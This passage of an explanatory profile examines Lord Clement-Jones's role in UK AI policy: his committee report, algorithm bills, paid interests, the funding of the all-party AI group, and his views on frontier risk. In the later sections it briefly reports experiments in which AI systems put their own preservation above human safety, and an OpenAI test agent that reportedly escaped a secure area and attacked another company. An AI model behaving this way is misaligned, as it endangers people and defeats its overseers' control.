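# Lord Clement-Jones in UK AI policy: his influence, industry links and critics

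## His work on AI in Parliament and what it has changed

Lord (Tim) Clement-Jones is a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. He chaired the Lords select committee on artificial intelligence in 2017–18, co-chairs Parliament's all-party group on AI, and speaks for his party on science and technology. He became a life peer in 1998, ten years after his term as the last chairman of the old Liberal Party. He is also a paid consultant on AI policy to the law firm DLA Piper. The UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page for him dates his role as digital spokesman from June 2017 and the wider science brief from February 2023. It lists only opposition posts and committee seats, including seats on the joint committee that examined the draft Online Safety Bill and the 2023 Lords committee on AI in weapon systems.

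A peer outside government has few ways to make law. He can table amendments to other people's bills or introduce a private member's bill, though few of those pass without ministers' help. He can also question ministers and sit on select committees, which take evidence and publish recommendations that the government replies to. The Lords can revise and delay most bills but rarely block them, so amendments that ministers dislike usually fail in the House of Commons. Lord Clement-Jones therefore has to rely mostly on persuasion, and a fair measure of his influence is how closely the policy others wrote matches what he had asked for.

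### UK AI policy from 2018 to December 2026

- **April 2018.** The Lords committee under Clement-Jones publishes *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* and advises against AI-specific regulation for the time being.
- **March 2023.** A Conservative government issues a white paper with five principles for existing regulators to apply. It proposes no AI statute.
- **July 2024.** Labour wins a general election. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models.
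- **2026.** The King's Speech, which lists the government's bills for the coming session, contains no AI bill.
- **July 2026.** The new government of Andy Burnham abolishes the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run AI policy since 2023.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems could improve themselves with little or no human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He offered companies independent evaluation of their models by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. He did not announce an AI bill. Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain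 prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek an international agreement before legislating at home.

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. His reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that American and Chinese companies do most of the frontier work, so Britain could lose access to their technology if it imposed a rule on its own. Constantin (2026) took her headline, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, from the same interview.

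In October the government tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If it survives, Britain will have statutory powers over AI developers even without an AI act.

### The 2018 select committee report

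The Lords set up the committee in June 2017 to look at the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Its thirteen members included the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond. He and Clement-Jones have since become the two peers most often associated with AI bills in the Lords. Over nine months the committee read about 225 written submissions and held 22 oral evidence sessions, then made 74 recommendations.

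The main proposal in *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, was an AI code for every sector, built on five principles. Under the code, AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and not be used to weaken the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities. All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI, and no AI system should be given the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. The committee presented these principles as a short-term framework that "could underpin regulation" later, and left enforcement to existing regulators. It also wanted a growth fund for small AI companies, a review of large technology companies' hold on data, and a global summit to agree norms for AI.

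The reception was warm. Artificial Lawyer covered the report under the headline *UK's House of Lords Publishes Landmark Report on AI Impact* (2018), the British Academy (2018) welcomed its principles, and the head of Microsoft UK welcomed the report as a whole. A welcome from such a large company means little, because the committee had asked industry for a voluntary scheme to tell consumers when AI was making significant decisions about them, which was easy to support.

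Ministers were also polite, but they conceded less than their tone suggested. On the voluntary scheme, the UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) left each business to decide whether and how to tell people about its use of AI. Ministers also refused the committee's most demanding recommendation, which called it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if that meant delay. They replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development and that, for some techniques, transparency was prohibitively difficult.

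Where ministers agreed with the committee, they had often begun to act before it reported. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) called the reply broadly supportive and noted that much of it described bodies the government was already creating: a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an Office for AI and an AI Council. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) records the minister giving the dates in the Lords debate of November 2018. The government had commissioned its own review of the AI industry from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti in early 2017. The review appeared that October, and an industrial strategy with AI near its centre followed in November. The Lords report came out five months later. The committee therefore cannot take credit for creating these bodies, and could at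 most shape what they did.

In the same debate, Clement-Jones called the outcome "a mixed scorecard" (Hansard, 2018). He welcomed the government's acceptance that public trust needed an ethical approach, the new centre's first studies (on bias and microtargeting), support for letting people move their data between services, and a retraining scheme. He was unhappy with the health department's qualified acceptance of transparency and with the education department, which he found defensive about skills. He was most unhappy with the Ministry of Defence for relying on a definition of autonomous weapons that he said no other country shared.

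The strongest evidence of a lasting effect is the 2023 white paper. It set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It left existing regulators to apply them, as the committee had advised five years earlier. He can fairly point to that similarity in method, but the wording differs. The white paper's list omits the committee's points about education and about the power to hurt or deceive, and is closer to the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The committee had also recommended a global summit, and Britain hosted one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But that was under a different prime minister and a year after ChatGPT had changed the politics of the subject, so the recommendation may have had nothing to do with it.

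In December 2020, the Lords Liaison Committee reviewed what had become of the recommendations. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020) reports its main findings that the government needed to coordinate its AI policy better, and that it was time to stop deciding what the ethics were and start building them into systems. Ministers replied in February 2021 in a letter addressed to Clement-Jones, the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They said they took the warning seriously, and noted that the AI Council, the government's own advisory body, had been making similar points in its roadmap.

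The committee's larger hope was that AI policy would follow the example of Mary Warnock's inquiry into human embryology and fertility treatment. In 1982 the government asked Warnock, a philosopher, to work out an ethical framework for the field before many of the techniques existed. Her inquiry led to a 1990 act of Parliament and a licensing authority that still operates. Members of the AI committee admired this, and Holmes told the Lords in 2018 that it had worked because the public took part and understood who would benefit and where the risks lay. In January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath proposed Warnock as the model for superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains). Clement-Jones replied that his committee had recommended the approach eight years before, "but sadly it has not been followed" (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

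The admission needs a small qualification, because Warnock's process led to a statute and a dedicated regulator, and the committee wanted neither in 2018. It wanted the earlier stage, a public debate about ethics before the technology arrived. Britain did not hold that debate either. Westminster Brief reports that when a peer asked for a Warnock-style commission in a separate Lords exchange on superintelligence, the minister pointed instead to the AI Security Institute's research.

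### The algorithm bill

His most persistent legislative project, much narrower than an AI act, is to make public bodies check the software that helps them make decisions about people, and tell those people that they use it.

Clement-Jones first tried to regulate public authorities' use of algorithms in November 2021, with the *Public Authority Algorithm Bill* (UK Parliament, 2021). It would have required an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured account of what a system might do to the people it affects, whenever an authority bought or built an automated decision system. It would also have created a minister for standards in algorithm use. The bill lapsed with the session. In 2024 he revived the idea in an amendment to the Conservative government's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, this time using the white paper's own principles. The amendment would have turned them from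 guidance into a legal duty, obliging authorities to "have due regard" to whether their systems were safe, secure and robust, transparent and explainable, and fair. JUSTICE and Public Law Project (2024), two legal reform charities, briefed peers in its favour. The data bill then fell because of the general election.

In September 2024 Lord Clement-Jones introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, modelled on a Canadian government directive. Before deploying a system, an authority would have had to complete an impact assessment and a transparency record. It would also have had to give notice on a public register when software made a decision wholly or partly, and give the person affected meaningful information about that decision. Further clauses covered monitoring, staff training and redress, and barred authorities from buying systems that nobody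 could scrutinise. The words "wholly or partly" matter because data protection law mainly guards against decisions a machine makes alone, while most official software advises a human, who may not examine the advice closely.

At the second reading of the *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (Hansard, 2024), Lord Clement-Jones cited a finding by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that an algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. He also cited a visa-sorting tool that the Home Office dropped in 2020 after a legal challenge over racial bias.

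Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the Labour minister, accepted the bill's aim but opposed the bill. She said government departments already had to publish details of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which ministers had made compulsory by policy so that officials could keep testing and revising it. The standard's form covers risks and alternatives, so in her view it did much of what an impact assessment would. People subject to fully automated decisions already had the right to be told, to ask for a human and to challenge the result. The government's new data bill would also require any human involvement to be meaningful, so approving a decision without considering it would not count.

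Clement-Jones thought this dangerously confident. The standard had no impact assessment, no requirement for human oversight and no ban on opaque systems, and he said it did not reach councils or the police. (Another minister, Lord Leong, later said that it did take in local authorities. Jones had said only that the standard was "recommended" beyond central government.)

The publication figures support both of them. The voluntary scheme produced little at first. Departments had published about nine records between 2022 and the autumn of 2024, while the Public Law Project knew of more than 55 automated systems in public use. But 14 more records appeared in December 2024, as Jones (2025) told the Conservative spokesman in a letter on the *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, and ten more had appeared by early February. Ministers could evidently get departments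 to publish records without an act.

Clement-Jones's bill did not start the work on the records, but it did oblige a minister to account for the delay in public, which was worth something. The previous government had announced the mandate months earlier, and the press had just reported how few records existed. On the day of the debate, the minister, Baroness Jones, said that a batch was finished and would be published within weeks.

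The Conservatives backed his aims but found the bill too prescriptive. Viscount Camrose suggested that public bodies should simply have due regard to the white paper's five principles. This was very close to the duty Clement-Jones had proposed in 2024, when Camrose was the minister for AI and could have taken it up.

The Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025, but this was a limited achievement, because nobody had tabled an amendment in committee and ministers, who disagreed with the bill, did not force a vote. The bill had its formal first reading in the Commons, and Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* page shows no activity after 7 February. It fell when the session ended in 2026. Clement-Jones got the Live Music Act 2012 through Parliament, but he has not done the same with a bill on AI.

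### Amendments, questions and international work

When Labour's Data (Use and Access) Bill loosened the rules on automated decisions, peers tabled a series of amendments to tighten them again, and Holmes credits many of those to Clement-Jones. By February 2025 ministers had promised a code from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on automated decisions in the public and private sectors, which Clement-Jones welcomed. The promised code is the best candidate for a concession on his subject, but several peers were pressing for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much of the credit is his. The concession on AI that became law in that bill, a duty on ministers to report on copyright and AI training, came after a long fight that the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron led and he supported.

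In a smaller case in September 2026, he moved amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on what he called a constitutional principle. They followed recommendations from the Lords committee that scrutinises ministers' powers to make rules by decree. Westminster Brief's *Lord Clement-Jones* page reports that he thanked the minister for agreeing to consider those recommendations before the next stage. The minister had not agreed to adopt them, and they were the committee's recommendations rather than Clement-Jones's own.

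His questions to ministers are his most visible work but produce the least. About eighteen months after the 2024 election, he asked what had happened to the manifesto promise of binding regulation, since the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft bill. The government replied that ministers do not speculate about future legislation. In July 2026 he asked whether Britain, having followed Australia on social media for under-16s, would also follow it on mandatory AI standards. Five days later he asked about the abolition of DSIT. Such questions keep a broken promise on the record, but they had not changed the government's position by December.

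Abroad, his main cause has been the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty on AI and human rights that Britain signed in 2024. A country must also ratify the treaty to be bound by it. He raised the convention in the Lords in February 2026, just after a minister had told peers that the government would legislate on AI "where necessary" (Hansard, 2026). In June he asked for a ratification date. He has also taken part in the OECD's parliamentary group on AI, and he has confidence in technical standards. He told a conference in 2025 that with strong international standards it would matter less how each country regulated (Hogg, 2025, *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation*).

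The all-party group is the hardest channel to assess. It is an informal group of MPs and peers with no official powers, and an outside organisation runs its secretariat. Ministers do not have to respond to it, so there is no record of proposals and replies. By January 2026 he had co-chaired it for nine years, which has probably made him well known among people who work on the subject. It is unclear whether any minister has changed a policy because of it.

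### Who is making the case for an AI law now

Clement-Jones can fairly claim to have helped put AI on Parliament's agenda early, and to have kept the state's use of algorithms there when few others tried to. Others deserve at least as much credit for the demand for a general AI law. Holmes introduced a bill for one in 2023 and has reintroduced it since, and Clement-Jones spoke in support of it in June 2026.

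The heaviest pressure that autumn came from two committees on which he does not sit. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI law. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a patchy legal framework in which many regulators deal with some AI harms and nobody coordinates them. The committee objected that powerful developers can pass liability down to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often worse placed to spot a risk. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the powers the state lacks, including a right of access to models, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop a dangerous system.

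Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, also wants a single AI regulator able to enforce the rules, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In 2018 Clement-Jones and his colleagues told the government it did not need one.

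## His paid work and the funding of the all-party AI group

Clement-Jones has worked for the law firm now called DLA Piper since at least 1999, a year after he entered the Lords. UK Parliament lists him as co-chair of its global government relations practice from 1999 to 2010, managing partner in London from 2011 to 2016, a partner until 2018 and a consultant since then. Government relations usually means lobbying, or advising clients on how to deal with ministers and officials. *Tim Clement-Jones*, an entry in the campaigners' wiki Powerbase, describes him as the founder of the firm's lobbying subsidiary. He was still a partner when he became chair of the Lords AI committee in June 2017.

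The Lords register of interests, the public record of peers' paid roles, shareholdings, gifts and similar interests, confirms his consultancy with DLA Piper. The entry dates from May 2022, when he updated several others, so it probably replaced an older one. It does not state his fee, so an outsider cannot tell how much of his income comes from the firm.

In March 2025 he registered a second post relevant to AI, as chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects money for writers when others copy their work. He sat on the advisory board of KCS Group Europe, a security and intelligence company, until January 2023.

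Conference organisers have paid for several of Lord Clement-Jones's trips. He went to AI events in the United Arab Emirates and Washington in 2019, and spoke about regulation at the Dubai AI Festival in April 2025. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for his flights and hotel for the festival. Hosts often cover a speaker's travel, and such hospitality is weak evidence that they influenced his views on British law.

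### What the Lords rules allow

Peers must register their outside interests and declare the relevant ones when they speak. An interest is relevant if a reasonable member of the public might think it affects how a peer does their parliamentary work. According to the anti-corruption group Transparency International UK (2026), the rules allow a peer to keep an interest in a lobbying firm, but not to try to influence Parliament or government for its clients or advise those clients on how to do so. A peer may still argue for something that helps whoever pays them, provided others would benefit too.

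That last permission is generous, since a peer on a drug company's payroll could ask for a subsidy for drug companies in general, though not for that company specifically.

In June 2026 Transparency International UK reported that 128 peers, almost one in six, held paid political advisory roles that carried a significant lobbying risk. Its researchers took the job titles of peers involved in recent breaches of the rules and searched the register for similar terms, such as "strategic advice", "public affairs" and paid membership of an advisory board. They therefore counted peers by job description, and many of the 128 may have done nothing wrong. The published findings name several peers but not Clement-Jones, whose current DLA Piper entry, "Consultant, DLA Piper UK LLP (law firm)", contains none of the search terms. The study helps explain how loose the rules are, but it supports no conclusion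 about him.

He declares the DLA Piper role, sometimes when it is barely relevant. UK Parliament's *Interests declared by members of the Special Public Bill Committee* shows that he declared it for a bill on electronic trade documents. According to Westminster Brief, he declared it again in July 2026 before his question about Australia's AI standards. He was briefer on the data bill in November 2024, when he just drew attention to "my AI interests in the register", as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024) records.

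Clement-Jones's declarations did not necessarily show whether DLA Piper's clients had an interest in a bill. In a 2013 debate on the Intellectual Property Bill, the Labour peer Lord Foulkes of Cumnock asked him whether any of them did. Clement-Jones answered that none were his personal clients, so he had no duty to register or declare them. Foulkes said he was not questioning what Clement-Jones had declared and only wanted to know the answer. Clement-Jones replied that the firm had "something like 80,000 clients" and that some of them were bound to have an interest in virtually everything that came before the House (Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property Bill [HL]*).

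This defence is reasonable, since no partner could list 80,000 clients before speaking, but it also supports much of Foulkes's point. If the firm's clients have a stake in nearly every bill, a peer who hears "consultant to DLA Piper" learns very little about who might gain from the speech.

### Does his record suit a law firm?

Law firms have a reason to favour regulation because companies pay them to explain it. A broad AI act would bring work to DLA Piper, and Clement-Jones now wants mandatory rules for AI.

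The timing does not fit this explanation well. In 2018 his committee advised against AI-specific regulation. He was a partner in the firm when he began that inquiry, and partners normally share in a firm's profits. He came to support firmer rules later, as a consultant, when his stake in those profits was probably smaller. If the firm's income had driven his views, one would expect them to have moved in the opposite direction.

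His bills on public-sector algorithms would also be an odd way to win business, since the duties fall on councils and government departments, not large companies. And if the strong international standards he favours worked as he hopes, international law firms would lose some of the work they now get from differences between national laws.

This deserves limited weight because DLA Piper does not have a single interest in AI policy. With so many clients, it must also act for companies that want fewer rules, and a suspicious reader could attribute his caution in 2018 to that work. Since the firm's interests could explain both his earlier position and his later one, neither position can show whether those interests influenced him.

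His defenders can also say that his paid work gives him practical knowledge. Few peers have had to tell a company what a data protection rule requires, and the House of Lords depends on members with outside careers. This is a fair point, but a commercial firm mostly hears from clients who can afford its fees. People wrongly flagged for benefit fraud, for whom the bill he has pursued most persistently was written, seldom can.

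Lord Clement-Jones describes his work as advice on AI policy and regulation. He is allowed to explain a new law to a client but not to coach the client on how to change it, and the register does not show in any detail what he advises on. There is no evidence here that he has broken this rule, but any assurance that he hasn't would have to come from him and the firm.

### Copyright and the authors' society

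His outside interests match his policies most closely on copyright. He wants AI developers to be open about the works they train on and to pay for licences to use them. Such licences could bring money to ALCS and its members, at the expense of the large AI companies.

In November 2025, the day before peers were due to begin talks with ministers on AI and copyright, Lord Clement-Jones declared interests in both ALCS and DLA Piper and asked whether the talks would be meaningless without a bill the next year. He suggested that the lack of a bill would show the influence of "big tech" on the government. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, told him it was too early to decide on legislation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). His accusation was slightly awkward because he chaired a body with its own stake in the outcome, but the rules allow it because a copyright bill would help writers and artists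 well beyond ALCS.

His support for copyright owners probably did not come from his ALCS post. He had been on their side for at least fifteen years before he took it, and ALCS probably chose him because he already agreed with it. By April 2024 he was vice-chair of the all-party groups on writers and music and of the Performers Alliance group, according to *Tim Clement-Jones*, a profile on the website of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. In January 2023 he registered an unpaid role as ambassador for Anti Copying in Design, which campaigns for designers' rights.

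The oldest evidence, from March 2010, is less favourable to him. He and other peers wanted to amend the Digital Economy Bill to let the High Court order internet providers to block websites with a substantial amount of pirated material. Clement-Jones defended the idea on Liberal Democrat Voice, a website for party members. He argued that about 35% of online infringement happened outside the file-sharing networks that the bill covered, often on sites beyond the reach of British courts. Judges would have to consider human rights and whether the copyright owner had made a reasonable effort to offer the material legally. The Lords backed the amendment by 165 votes to 140, defeating the government, as UK Parliament's *Digital Economy Bill [HL]* (2010) shows.

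The amendment's wording had come from the record industry. According to ITPro's *Latest Digital Economy amendment sticks to lobbyist proposal*, it was almost identical to a text from the BPI, the trade body for British record companies, except for an addition about national security. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital freedoms, accepted that lobby groups often draft amendments and that his own did so. But he objected that the BPI had twice got nearly everything it wanted on a sensitive subject. The BPI replied that all sides put their proposals in legal language, and that the opposition parties had made changes before tabling the amendment.

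Monica Horten, who writes on internet policy, directly accused Clement-Jones of a conflict of interest in *UK Liberal Democrats rise against Net blocking* (Horten, 2010). She pointed out that DLA Piper advised media companies and owners of intellectual property, and concluded that he stood to benefit personally. Her evidence does not establish this. The clients she found under his own name in the register were Eli Lilly, a drug company, and a medical technology firm, neither of which had much to gain from blocking music sites. DLA Piper might have picked up some litigation, but she gave no figure for that and no reason to think it would have noticeably raised his pay.

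He also faced political opposition within his own party, where twenty-five election candidates signed an open letter calling the blocking power "draconian and unworkable". The amendment was later dropped in the Lords, although Out-Law's *Government will reintroduce site-blocking power in Commons* reported that ministers had promised their own version.

The episode counts against the theory that ALCS bought his support, but it raises a different worry about whom he listens to, because he was willing to table a trade body's text with few changes in a dispute where the other side felt shut out. He still sympathises with the creative industries on AI and copyright. Anyone who thinks he is too close to the technology companies has to explain why he is fighting them on the issue where he has the clearest outside interest.

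### Who pays for the all-party group

The money for the all-party group on AI goes to Big Innovation Centre, not to Clement-Jones. Big Innovation Centre is the London organisation that provides the group's secretariat, arranges its meetings and publishes the results. In its 2023–24 programme, it described the group as "sustained by sponsorship and membership" and listed "policy impact" among the things that sponsors' money supports. *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*, on Big Innovation Centre's website, presents the group to industry and academics as a chance to take part in policymaking and legislation.

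Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* lists the register entries from 2017 to 2024. *APPG Register Changes* (2026), from the civic technology charity mySociety, covers changes in the year to October 2025.

| Period | Registered payers of the secretariat |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| 2020 | Thirteen, including Microsoft, Oracle, Deloitte, PwC and two law firms |
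| 2021 and 2022 | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| 2023 and 2024 | British Standards Institution, Brunel University, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | Nineteen, including BT, Deloitte, EY, Santander, two law firms, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Queen Mary University of London |
| January to October 2026 | None listed |

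Most of the regular payers are law firms, accountants and consultancies, which make money when other businesses adopt AI and need help with it. Microsoft and Oracle appear only in 2020. DLA Piper does not appear in any of these lists, although its competitors CMS and Osborne Clarke do.

He has had other ties to organisations linked to the group. Queen Mary University of London helped to pay for the secretariat in 2024–25, and he chaired the university's council from 2017 to 2025, a role listed in the register as non-financial. In April 2021 he registered a consultancy with Big Innovation Centre, India, which shares the secretariat's name. The consultancy ended in May 2021, but he did not tell the registrar until May 2022. Leaving an interest he no longer had on the register for most of a year was careless, but it was hardly an attempt to conceal anything.

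The group also has an advisory board. According to the 2023–24 programme, its members represented partner organisations and were to meet quarterly to help set strategy. According to Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the board had twenty members in June 2026. Thirteen came from businesses, including Meta, BT and Deloitte, and four were academics. The other three came from the British standards body, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches policy for advanced AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on them.

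Business has most of the seats, but the group's programme does not look like one Meta would have chosen. In May 2026 the group held a session on Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and its November programme included one on fairness in automated welfare decisions. Sponsors may still gain less visible benefits, such as regular access to MPs and peers interested in AI.

Disclosure is the weakest part of the arrangement. The group thanked thirteen supporters in its 2023–24 programme. BT, Cognizant, Duolingo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were among them, but are not among the seven payers registered for those years. This is not necessarily a breach, as they may have paid for something other than the secretariat or joined too late to be included in the entry.

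The 2026 entry is harder to excuse because, as mySociety shows, it names Big Innovation Centre as the only source of funding. It values the secretariat at between £49,501 and £51,000 for nearly nine months. The previous entry, worth just over £90,000 for a full year, listed nineteen payers. Meta has a seat on the board, but the register doesn't show whether it also pays.

An MP is formally responsible for an all-party group's register entry, but Lord Clement-Jones, who has co-chaired the AI group for nine years, could ask for its funders to be named. According to mySociety, the data centres group's entry also left out its funders until May 2026, when it added that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying its secretariat. The AI group had not made a similar change by the end of June.

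## Does he put present harms before frontier risk?

Nearly everything Clement-Jones has tried to put into law on AI concerns present harms, the damage that systems in use already do to people. Those who worry more about frontier risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, raise the serious objection that a company could obey all such laws and still build a model nobody can control. Rules against bias cover the decisions a system makes, transparency rules require disclosure that a machine helped make them, and data protection law limits the information that goes in.

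Peers who make this argument in the Lords direct it at ministers, not at Clement-Jones. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, did so in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Ministers regulate most AI at the point of use, through each sector's existing regulator, and Watson said this left a major gap because serious risks begin at the point of development. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had kept its Mythos model from the public because of what it could do, and Watson did not want Britain to rely on the next company being as careful.

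Clement-Jones now says much the same. He came to it late, though, and the remedies he asks for would only partly deal with it.

### His record before 2026

His committee's 2018 report dealt with narrow AI, meaning systems that do particular tasks, and mostly set aside general intelligence. That was defensible when language models could barely write a coherent page. The report's principle against AI with the power to hurt or deceive people could have covered a model that escaped human control, but it relied on existing regulators, none of which supervised model development.

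In 2020–21 he sat on a Lords committee that studied how well Britain prepares for extreme risks. The witnesses at a hearing in January 2021 included Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021), Clement-Jones asked how risk assessment could inform the governance of new technology. He also asked about the planned regulator for online harms, the risks from government's own use of technology, and the value of regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). Stephen Cave, another Cambridge witness, said that officials were wrong to list technology as a few separate dangers, because AI would affect many risks at once, as steam power had. Clement-Jones asked him whether this called for more centralised compliance. He was interested in who would be in charge, and he did not ask that morning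 about losing control of AI. One hearing is thin evidence, but it fits the rest of his record at the time.

By July 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Clement-Jones had begun to cite general intelligence as a reason to act. He said in a CXOTalk interview, *Responsible AI, Public Policy, and Social Impact* (2023), that if governments did not start on guardrails now, it would be too late by the time general intelligence arrived. He was nervous about Meta's release of Llama, a powerful model that anyone could download and adapt, and wanted Meta to publish a full impact assessment. He did not accept calls for a moratorium. He thought politicians could quickly agree on standards for testing and monitoring, "whether or not it's obligatory". When the interviewer asked what counted as high-risk AI, he gave the example of live facial recognition.

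Three days later the Lords debated advanced AI. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, spent his five minutes on the possible extinction of humanity, and asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane whose engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing (Hansard, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*). Clement-Jones spoke more broadly, about bias, privacy, deepfakes, false information, autonomous weapons and threats to national security, and called public trust "the key and most pressing challenge". He waited until the end of a string of questions to ask the minister whether Britain needed to regulate before general intelligence arrived, and he credited the idea to other peers (Hansard (2023)).

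His 2024 book, *Living with the Algorithm: Servant or Master?*, seems to have the same emphasis. In a review for the accountants' institute ICAEW, Sinclair (2024) called it "sober, but non-apocalyptic". Clement-Jones opened the book with a warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari that we should regulate AI before it regulates us. Sinclair picked out more ordinary worries, such as how young professionals will gain experience once AI does the routine work. He was writing for readers in corporate finance, so he may have left out darker chapters. Still, the criticism describes Clement-Jones fairly well up to 2024, because he mentioned frontier risk but put most of his effort elsewhere.

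### The speeches of January 2026

On 8 January 2026 Fairfax opened another debate, prompted by a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control. He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to ban it. Clement-Jones said he agreed with Fairfax's reasons for holding the debate (Hansard, 2026) but did not take up the three demands.

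Clement-Jones began by citing, as cause for alarm, a large cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected, which used AI agents, and experiments reported by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in which AI systems put their own preservation ahead of human safety. He then pressed ministers for binding legislation ahead of superintelligence, with clear mandates rather than advisory powers. He suggested basing it on ISO standards, which are international and mostly voluntary, for matters such as risk management, testing and transparency. He also wanted a definition of safety that covered financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks. His list of risks came almost word for word from an Institution of Engineering and Technology briefing that Baroness Browning had quoted a few minutes earlier. His other two subjects were the AI skills shortage and AI's energy use.

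The criticism has some force here. Standards for testing and monitoring would make a developer more careful, but they would not necessarily stop it from building something dangerous. A regulator responsible for both reputational harm and loss of control would also have plenty of easier work to do before it got to loss of control.

Clement-Jones was sharper when he interrupted the minister, Lord Leong, to ask whether the government's approach gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out where to regulate. He had already told peers that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, and that up to £15 million would go to research on keeping advanced AI controllable. The work is useful, but developers submit to the tests voluntarily, so it does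 not settle whether they are getting a free pass.

Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath held a debate on an international moratorium. Clement-Jones made his best argument on frontier risk in his speech that day (Hansard, 2026). He said that the big AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, that many experts think it could arrive within five to ten years, and that nobody has a method for controlling a system smarter than people. Ministers nevertheless concentrate on how people use AI tools, he argued, and neglect how companies develop them. He said rules about the use of superintelligence will fail because people will already have lost the ability to control it once it exists. "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator," he concluded, at least not sector by sector.

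That line is memorable, but it is the weakest step in his argument. Regulators often know less than the firms they supervise, and they cope because they can fine or prosecute the people in charge. The deciding question is whether anyone can still control the system. If nobody can, a rule about development is as useless as a rule about use, unless the state applied it before control was lost. His argument is about timing, and I think it holds up well on those terms.

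An AI system does not have to be superintelligent to cause harm before anyone adopts it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI realised (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A regulator that waits for a hospital or a bank to adopt a product would have had nothing to inspect, because the agent was still in testing.

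Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government in January, said existing regulators were best placed to understand AI in their own sectors. She added that the institute was tracking capabilities that could help AI evade human control. She did not address his point about a system more intelligent than its regulator.

Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, raised a harder objection to a moratorium by the West alone. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so a country that stopped might leave North Korea or al-Qaeda to build it. Clement-Jones had already cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as proof that rivals can agree quickly. He wrongly said every country signed it within two years; universal ratification took until 2009. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, also a Conservative, had given a better answer to Markham's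 objection in the earlier debate, when he pointed out that the most advanced systems need scarce chips and very large data centres, which governments could monitor.

### Does he support a ban?

Clement-Jones told the Lords on 29 January that he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal by more than 300 prominent figures. He said the signatories wanted international limits, including a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus on how to do it safely.

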